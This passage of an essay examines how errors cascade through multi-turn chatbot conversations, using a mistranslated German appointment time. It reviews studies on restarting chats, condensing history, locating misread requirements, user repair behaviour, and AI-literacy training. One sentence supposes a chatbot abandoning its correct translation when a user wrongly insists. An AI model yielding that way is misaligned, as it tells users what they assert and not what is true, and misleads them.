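When the model could see the chatbot's replies, most of the benefit disappeared, and in maths and Python the result was worse than doing nothing. Telling the model to rely only on what the user had said did not fully restore the benefit. These were single runs on small sets of problems that the model usually failed, so the exact percentages mean little, but the drop appeared in all three tasks.

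Summarizing the whole chat accurately works less well than rebuilding it. If the chat contains a wrong time, an accurate summary will repeat it. On a full set of 107 database conversations, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the complete history, 75.7% after AC3 had rebuilt the conversation, and between 47.7% and 53.3% with an accurate summary of the history. The model writing the summaries had instructions to preserve content, and it did not point out a mistake by the chatbot in any of 340 summaries.

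AC3 treats the user's messages as the truth about the task. The tenant's messages may also be wrong, though, because the request for the calendar entry may have repeated the mistranslated time. Only the landlord's German message predates the error. The tenant can therefore safely start the new chat with that message, the landlord's confirmation of 15:30 and a new statement, in their own words, of what they want.

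Starting again also loses any useful work that exists only in the chatbot's replies. The AC3 researchers tested this with simulated phone-support calls, where the results of technical checks appeared only in the assistant's messages. With the full history, three models solved between 68% and 79% of the cases. Without the assistant's messages, they solved none, because they kept repeating checks they had already made. AC3 did not beat the full history there either. The tenant faces a mild form of this problem when asking for "a friendlier second paragraph" in a new chat without the first draft. The tenant can solve it by correcting the time in the draft and then pasting it in.

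### When software condenses the history

Some systems shorten long conversations automatically. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works in the background. Once enough turns have built up (four, in the version that did best), a language model rewrites them as a single short exchange, guided by worked examples of what to keep. The latest turn stays unchanged. A simple rule based on word counts prevents condensing when the user has supplied a lot of text and the chatbot's replies keep returning to the same content.

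In ten-turn conversations, this cut the history by up to 72%. Across ten test sets, performance did not differ reliably from performance with the full history. Scores rose from 81.1% to 86.8% on commands to software, but fell from 94.2% to 92.2% on a test of recalling earlier instructions.

Condensing the conversation history is mainly a way to save space, and it comes late as a repair. The AC3 paper tested a rebuilt version of the method on 107 database conversations, and it changed the history in only six because most ended before condensing began. When set to condense after two turns, the method scored lower than keeping the full history. The paper notes that this test is weak evidence about long conversations, which the method is designed for.

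When a program automatically condenses a long chat, the user can't be sure what text the model still receives. The tenant may be able to scroll up and see "halb vier" while the model receives only a condensed version with "4:30". Pasting the German message in again with the correction takes little effort and ensures that the model has the original wording.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The tenant can trace the wrong time to the English translation by looking for where it first appears. This works because the later steps copied it. But often the user knows only that the result is wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a method called LOCI for such cases.

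Their example is a flight booking. The assistant asks what departure time would suit, and the user answers, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant records the opposite, that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. From then on it can't propose the right flight, whatever else it asks. When it eventually suggests a flight and the user says no, the refusal shows that there is an error but not which recorded requirement is wrong.

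LOCI gives each requirement a probability of having ruled out what the user really wanted. It considers every flight the user might have in mind and works out which of the recorded requirements would have to be wrong for that flight to be the right one. The score of requirement i is the total probability of all the flights it excludes:

cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) [1 − ℓᵢ(x)].

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants flight x, given the refusal, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if requirement i allows flight x and 0 otherwise. The method computes b(x) by multiplying a prior probability for each flight by one factor per requirement. If the flight fits the requirement, the factor is ρ, the assumed reliability of the assistant's interpretations. If it doesn't fit, the factor is (1 − ρ)q, where q reflects how likely that particular misreading would be. The rejected flight gets probability zero, and the other probabilities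 are scaled to add up to one.

Suppose the assistant has recorded three requirements for a flight: before 6 p.m., direct, and under €200. The user has rejected a direct flight at 2 p.m. for €170, and four other flights remain. With equal prior probabilities, ρ = 0.9 and q = 1, the factors are 0.9 for a requirement that fits and 0.1 for one that doesn't.

| Flight | Requirements that would have to be wrong | Product of factors | b(x) |
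|---|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m., direct, €180 | Time | 0.081 | 33.2% |
| 8 p.m., direct, €190 | Time | 0.081 | 33.2% |
| 3 p.m., one stop, €150 | Direct | 0.081 | 33.2% |
| 7 p.m., one stop, €250 | All three | 0.001 | 0.4% |

The time requirement excludes the first, second and fourth flights, so its score is about 67%. "Direct" scores 34% and the price 0.4%. Time is the requirement most likely to have been misread because it excludes two of the likely flights, while "direct" excludes only one. The scores can add up to more than 100% because several requirements may be wrong at once.

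The method then compares the highest score with two thresholds. It keeps the requirement and continues if the score is below the lower threshold, asks the user to confirm if the score is between the two (for example, "Do you want to leave before 6 p.m.?"), and drops the requirement without asking if the score is above the upper one. Asking takes the user an extra turn, but if the method drops a correct requirement, it may have to collect it again later.

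Morosini and colleagues tested LOCI mainly on games of Twenty Questions, in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to guess an animal, food, object or place. After the first wrong guess, recovering with LOCI took 46% to 79% fewer questions, checks and wrong guesses than with the best alternative in each category. On average, LOCI needed about 8 more interactions, while restarting the game took about 42.

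How well restarting in a new chat works depends on the task. It did poorly in Twenty Questions, where the model had to find its way to the answer again and could misunderstand something at every step. In a second experiment, with hotel and restaurant bookings, restarting was the best of the alternatives to LOCI, at 3.17 interactions against LOCI's 2.63. There the model could recover a lost requirement with one direct question. The tenant's task is closer to a booking, since pasting in one German message restores most of what matters.

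The same small model was also poor at finding its own mistakes. Recovery took longer when Llama chose which of its earlier interpretations to check than it did with LOCI, which shortened recovery by 41% on average. This gives the tenant a reason not to rely on asking the old chat where it went wrong, though a stronger model might do better.

The tenant can't use LOCI directly, because it needs a complete list of what the user might want, a goal that stays the same, and reliable answers to its checks. Such a list is easy to produce for flights, but not for everything a letter might mean. The researchers also simulated the users. Still, a user can use the middle option by asking the chatbot to write out the dates, amounts and conditions it is working with, and comparing each one with the original request.

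### What people do when a chat goes wrong

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest record of how people respond. The Stanford University team studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data through Clio, a tool that uses a language model to label each conversation and reports only on groups of similar ones.

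Friction appeared in 49.7% of the conversations. The term covered anything that slowed the user down, including vague requests and rounds of clarification, so this figure is not an error rate. In 42% of the cases of friction, the user and the model both contributed, typically when the user left something out of the request and the model then misread it.

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In 49.7% they repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting the output or supplying something missing. In 22.3% they reworded the request. Only 0.8% restarted the conversation within the same thread.

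The study also recorded whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, learning or a better result. It was productive in 81.5% of cases where users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of cases where they corrected a factual error. Direct repairs of all kinds were productive in 61.8% of cases. Rewording was productive less often, and when users reworded a request after removing an image, 40.4% of cases were unproductive.

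Challenging the model has the best figures, but they don't reliably rank the methods because users chose their own response. Somebody who can challenge a model's reasoning has usually spotted a specific fault and knows something about the subject, so they might have got a good result by other means as well. Someone without that knowledge, like the tenant with the translation from German, can't challenge the model in this way.

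The labels have limits too. A model decided what counted as productive, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking its decisions against the Claude conversations. They had developed each label on ten conversations from a public collection, revising the instructions until the model agreed with them on all ten. A model also can't always determine from a transcript whether the user was right. If a British tenant told the chatbot that "halb vier" means half past four, and the chatbot abandoned its correct answer of 3:30, the model could label the exchange a successful correction.

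The study could not detect users leaving for a new chat, so the 0.8% doesn't show that people rarely start again, and the study can't show whether they would have done better there. Laban and colleagues compared the same task with and without a failed conversation before it, but only with a simulated user and two old models. Their advice to restart is compatible with the finding that many direct repairs seem to go well.

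A rough calculation shows when to try a correction before restarting. Suppose a correction takes one message and works with probability s, and restarting in a new chat takes k messages and always works. Correcting first and restarting only if that fails takes 1 + (1 − s)k messages on average, which is less than k whenever s is greater than 1/k. If restarting would take five messages, a correction is worth trying first if it works more than one time in five.

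This assumes that the user can tell whether the correction worked. The tenant can see "15:30" in the new German reply, so one attempt at a correction makes sense. If the mistake were in a sentence about who pays for the repair, the tenant would not know whether the new German sentence was any better. It would then be safer to start a new chat and run the checks for outgoing messages. This is also better when a corrected error comes back.

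### What has already left the chat

These methods all repair the conversation, or at least the next answer, but they don't change what the tenant has already sent, saved or decided. No study seems to have tested how well people trace an error's consequences outside the conversation, so the following steps are based on how errors spread rather than on an experiment.

The tenant can start by searching for the wrong time in every form it can take, which here means "4:30", "16:30", "half four" and the German "halb fünf". This will find the copies, such as the calendar entry and the line in the tenant's notes. It won't find the dentist's appointment from three to four, which contains none of those words and exists only because the tenant believed the repairman was coming later. To find such cases, the tenant has to go through what happened after the mistranslation and ask what would have been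 different with the right time.

Shao and colleagues rate how much is at stake in a task by how hard the outcome is to undo, who else it affects and how serious a mistake would be. These criteria are also useful for deciding which errors to fix first. Of the conversations with a task they could rate, 56% were at least "consequential", so many people who find an error will have something to put right outside the chat.

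| Where the error went | Who relies on it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| German reply confirming 16:30 | The landlord, perhaps the repairman | Send a correction |
| Dentist's appointment from three to four | The dentist and the tenant | Move it, if there is time |
| Notes about the flat | The tenant and any later chat that uses the file | Correct the file and any copies |
| Calendar entry | The tenant | Change it |

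The first step is to contact the landlord, because other people may already be acting on the reply. The landlord may have taken the mistaken confirmation of "16:30" as a request for a later visit and asked the repairman to come then. Even a correct new translation of the original message would then give a time that no longer applies, which is another reason to ask the landlord directly.

Correcting the notes is less urgent but easier to forget, and if they stay uncorrected, they would carry the wrong time into any later chat. A chatbot that remembers facts between chats may also have stored the wrong time, so the tenant should check its memory.

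The tenant has to decide whether to move the dentist appointment or ask for a different repair time before writing to the landlord, since a second correction would add to the confusion. The message should say plainly that the earlier confirmation was a mistake and give the day and time in digits. The tenant should check the message outside the chat before sending it, because it will go through the same kind of translation as the reply that caused the trouble.

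## What users need to be taught, and how much can be asked of them

To undo the wrong appointment, the tenant had to know that a chatbot's old replies stay in the conversation, that the landlord's German message was worth keeping, and that a back-translation can match a draft that is wrong. Someone who only wants to know when the repairman is coming has probably never learned any of this. Courses in machine translation literacy teach some of it. Lynne Bowker, a translation scholar then at the University of Ottawa, ran several between 2019 and 2021, before people translated with chatbots.

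### What the courses teach

Savoldi and colleagues trace the concept of machine translation literacy to Bowker and Buitrago Ciro's *Machine Translation and Global Research* (2019). The book is for researchers, who often have to read and publish in English whatever their first language, and for the librarians who might teach them. It proposes four modules: why machine translation matters for scholarly work, how the systems function, how to write a text that is easy to translate, and how to correct the translation.

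The book's ten writing guidelines are meant to remove ambiguity before the software translates the text. They include using short sentences, keeping to one term for each thing, and avoiding idioms. They help only with outgoing messages, since the tenant can't rewrite the landlord's German. Following them can also cause translation errors. One guideline is to use nouns instead of personal pronouns, but in the tenant's letter about a guest, the "She" in "She will need a key" is the only sign that the friend is a woman. "My friend will need a key" follows the guideline but removes the word that a correct German translation depends on.

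*Machine translation use outside the language industries* (Bowker, 2021) describes a module for students who are not training as translators. The module covers how systems learn from data, when to tell readers that a text is machine-translated, how to weigh the risk of a mistake, and how to get better output by changing the input. In the part on risk, students learn to distinguish reading a friend's post from writing to a prospective employer. They also learn not to paste bank details or health information into free tools.

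Many of Bowker's students had believed that all translation tools ran on the same engine and would give the same result. Someone who believes this has no reason to try a second tool, which is one of the few useful checks on an incoming message.

The courses are weaker at teaching people to judge a translation. Bowker's students mostly wanted help with writing in English. They were studying in English, so they could read the output and correct it. The tenant can improve the style of an English translation but can't tell whether it matches the German.

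Carpuat and colleagues add the translation brief, which comes from professional practice. Before starting, a professional translator asks what the translation is for, who will read it and where it will appear. Lay users may not realise that any of this matters. A brief for the tenant's reply could be "This is a polite message to my landlord confirming that I will be at home on Tuesday at 15:30." With a chatbot, a brief also supplies details that the model would otherwise have to guess.

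Savoldi and colleagues describe a warning as only an initial signal, after which users need to know how to recover from the error. They also want users to have plain information about the technology's limits, including how much its quality varies between languages.

### What changes over several requests

The research on how errors spread suggests five points for a lesson on cascading errors, with unequal support.

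| Lesson | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier replies are input for later ones | The model receives its own mistakes along with everything else in the chat | Experiments that planted, removed or replaced replies, with effects that varied by model and task |
| A good summary does not confirm the translation | A faithful copy repeats the mistake | Inference from how copying works |
| Keep the original text | Later steps can't recover a detail that an intermediate text has lost | A mathematical result, and experiments on answering questions across languages |
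| Check before doing anything that is hard to undo | Correcting a translation does not unsend a message | Inference |
| If a correction fails, start a new chat from the original | The new chat leaves the wrong replies behind | Experiments with simulated users and mostly older or smaller models, with exceptions |

Keeping the original is the easiest of these to teach because it takes no theory and almost no effort. Several of the other checks also depend on it. The point about summaries is harder to teach, since people easily mistake agreement for confirmation. A teacher could hand out the tenant's translation, summary, calendar entry and reply, and ask students which two texts they would have to compare to find the mistake. Most people would probably start by comparing the English ones.

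Bowker's lesson on risk needs a change too. Her students learn to judge the stakes before deciding whether machine translation is suitable. In a chat, the stakes can rise after the user has decided to use the model, as they did for the tenant. Users therefore need to be taught to ask how much a mistake would matter both at the start and before each action outside the chat.

The last lesson should keep its condition, because a simpler rule, such as "always start a new chat," would make users throw away useful work.

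### Whether teaching works

In November 2019, 23 international business students at Concordia University in Montreal attended a 90-minute workshop on machine translation. Bowker's *Machine translation literacy instruction for international business students* reports that afterwards 87% agreed they had learned something new, 74% felt confident that they could use the tools more effectively, and 74% intended to use them more. Nobody tested whether the students had become better at finding errors, so the workshop may have exposed them to more errors without improving their ability to catch them.

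Bowker later tried five teaching formats, from a one-hour library session to an 18-hour summer course. The available results are again students' opinions, which were favourable. She points out that a single workshop gives the teacher no chance to see whether people behave differently later.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that evidence on AI training for educators rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. This is a common weakness, and people's confidence can also be misleading. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more.

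*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) measured the behaviour of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Two days before the test, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. After the explanation, they practised predicting whether a request would get a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the request, on topics unrelated to the test.

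In the test, each pupil solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Every problem came with a suggested request, but the pupils didn't know that three of the six were underspecified.

| Measure | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an underspecified request | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

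When judging whether the chatbot was right, pupils from the workshop were also better at distinguishing replies to complete requests from replies to underspecified ones. Among pupils without the training, those who replaced a good suggestion with their own wording tended to get worse results. Suspicion alone was not enough for them to know what a request needed to contain. The pupils' ratings of their own attitudes and habits had no clear relation to how well they did.

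The study is encouraging but has limits. The researchers assigned whole classes to the two groups rather than randomly assigning individual pupils, and they left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Two days is also a short time. The workshop did not teach pupils to verify facts against outside sources, which is what the tenant needs to do. Readers can often see that an answer is too general, but a specific answer like "Tuesday at 4:30" looks complete even when it is wrong.

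A randomised trial with a shorter lesson found no such benefit. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some final-year high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary, the text made students ignore correct advice more often.

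General calls for caution also seem not to help. Peters and Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes with the help of an AI system whose advice got worse during the experiment. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports that urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

Much longer training does not fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions containing deliberate, serious errors. About 70% consulted the model, and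 physicians in the group with the errors scored significantly lower. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar announcement, reports a difference of 14 percentage points.

All 44 physicians had the same training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. They might have, since the KAUST announcement also describes a randomised trial in which AI literacy training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. But physicians in that trial could have become more accurate by making better use of good advice, without catching more bad advice.

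The French workshop gave pupils a procedure and time to practise it, while Puppart and Aru's students only read a text. That may explain the different results, although the tasks, ages and outcomes also differed. This explanation would fit the museum study, in which trying harder to compare two texts did not help people who knew no Spanish. If it is right, a lesson for the tenant should focus on what to do with a doubtful time or amount, with little on the general message that chatbots make mistakes.

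Ready-made wording may help. Xiao and colleagues followed 87 university educators who took an online course and built chatbots for their work. The educators adopted the parts of a prompt that the course supplied a template for, but rarely used strategies without one. They tested ordinary uses of their chatbots and seldom went back to improve them. They had not tested 74% of the ways users later tried to misuse the chatbots. The tenant might forget a principle but keep a sentence such as "Here is the original message. Which day and time does it give, on a 24-hour clock?"

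Another approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) explains that a pattern has to cover many cases and have an unusually high error rate, because people can't remember a long list of rare exceptions. A warning about German half hours is easy to remember but useless for most messages, while a warning about all times covers far more, but many of the times it flags will be right.

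The same paper identifies a problem with measuring success by correct answers. Someone may correctly decide not to rely on a model and still get the answer wrong because they can't solve the problem alone. A tenant who doubts a model's translation of "halb vier" as "4:30" has learned the lesson even if they don't know what the phrase means, so the right measure is whether they ask the landlord.

None of these studies tests cascading errors, and no published trial of training seems to either. Such a trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant a wrong time in a first translation, have participants produce a summary and a reply from it, and count how many send the wrong time. They would also have to count how many participants question a correct translation, since a lesson can reduce errors simply by making people distrust everything.

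*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* suggests that its museum task could be a model for training, since simulated errors could let people experience the consequences without waiting for a real mistake. Many visitors asked about machine translation afterwards, but the study did not measure whether they had learned anything.

### The case for leaving it to developers

Training won't teach the tenant German, so at best it can teach them to get help from another tool or person, which takes time. Two checks per exchange, a carefully worded question in a new chat and a search through the calendar are a lot to ask of someone who only needs a tap repaired.

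The people who most need such training are the least likely to get it. Savoldi and colleagues note that vulnerable groups and speakers of languages that technology serves badly are still difficult to reach. Bowker found that students who don't know they need a workshop may not sign up for it. The literacy project's website, *Using machine translation is easy. Using it critically requires thought*, starts with researchers and leaves newly arrived immigrants and schoolchildren for later. In *Machine Translation Literacy as a Social Responsibility*, Bowker (2019) proposes that translators work with libraries to reach a broader public. That is sensible, but her own five training formats reached a few hundred students in 20 months, whereas a company can change what every user of its chatbot sees within a day.

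Developers can change a lot. Carpuat and colleagues suggest keeping the original text easy to reach beside the translation and putting a second translation tool on the same screen. Shao and colleagues call for interfaces that show intermediate steps, so that users can detect errors early, and for models that can work through a long conversation without bias from earlier mistakes. A chatbot could also ask for clarification when a phrase has two plausible meanings. Savoldi and colleagues cite evidence that users prefer warnings and guidance to having the software withhold a doubtful translation.

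Adding the original German to the calendar entry, as in "Tuesday 16:30, from 'halb vier'", is a small change, but it might help the tenant most. Any later chat that used the calendar would have the original words, and a German-speaking friend could easily see the mistake.

However, the tenant might trust the entry more because it came with a source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured this risk among physicians. When a model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice in 77% of cases, up from 34% without one. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice in only 35% of cases, down from 92%. These physicians could presumably read what was cited, so a quoted German phrase could be even more misleading for somebody who can't read German.

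Clarifying questions have a different weakness because the model must first recognise its doubt. If it misreads "halb vier" (German for 3:30) as 4:30 and sees no ambiguity, it won't ask. Telling GPT-4o that it could ask for clarification barely raised its scores in split conversations. Users may also dislike checks that slow them down, since Savoldi and colleagues report that some people prefer a riskier interaction to a more reliable one that demands their attention.

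The argument for shifting the burden from users to developers is still strongest at the first translation, where the user can do least and software can do a lot. Developers can keep the source text attached, run a second translation and flag any disagreement without the user having to learn anything. But they can't know that the tenant has booked a dentist because of the answer, or that the tenant could easily phone the landlord. Users still have to keep track of what they have done because of an answer and whom they could ask about it, which is much less to teach than how language models work.

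Legal duties to teach people about AI have so far fallen mainly on organisations. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies and public bodies that provide AI systems or use them professionally to take measures towards sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others operating the systems for them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such measures. Neither text would require anyone to train a private tenant or cover any particular kind of error, including errors that build up over several steps. Public courses could fill some of the gap. Savoldi and colleagues urge translation researchers to contribute to such efforts, and give the online course Elements of AI as an example.

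### Whether better models make the lessons obsolete

Newer models damage documents much less over repeated edits than older ones did. If translation errors also become rare enough, teaching people to look for them could waste more time than the errors do.

A rough calculation shows when that happens. Let c be the time a check takes, e the chance that a translation contains a serious error, and v the chance that the check exposes it. If finding the error prevents all the damage, the check is worth doing when the error would cost more time than

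c / (e × v).

A second translation would take the tenant a minute. Under the earlier assumptions about two translation systems, it would expose 82% of errors and conflict with 5% of correct translations.

| Chance of a serious error | Check if a mistake would cost more than | False alarms per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 minutes | About 1 |
| 1% | 2 hours | About 6 |
| 0.1% | 20 hours | About 61 |

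A tenant who misses the repairman might lose half a day, which justifies a check at the first two error rates but not at the third. Missing the deadline for ending a lease could cost months of rent, which justifies a check at all three. Time spent on false alarms raises the thresholds further, though a better second system would also raise fewer false alarms. As models improve, fewer things are therefore worth checking, and a course that taught people to check every message would go out of date.

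The usual reply is that people check less as errors become rarer. Shao and colleagues predict that overtrust may grow even as accuracy improves, because the output also sounds more fluent and confident. They have no data on this, but it is plausible, because a long run of good results gives users little warning of an error.

However, less checking can't by itself cancel out the improvement. If errors become ten times rarer and people stop checking altogether, fewer errors will get past them than before, unless they used to catch more than nine in ten. They almost certainly didn't, since people in the experiment on sharing translations missed far more than one in ten even with help.

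The danger is that people will use the better model for more serious tasks. A tenant who has had no trouble using it for appointments may use it for the lease, and then for a dispute over the deposit. If errors are ten times rarer but each does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is the same, and the tenant has lost the habit of checking.

Progress will also be uneven. Savoldi and colleagues point out that language technology still serves speakers of many languages poorly. A lesson may still be worth an hour for somebody whose landlord writes in Igbo after it has stopped being worth that time for somebody whose landlord writes in German.
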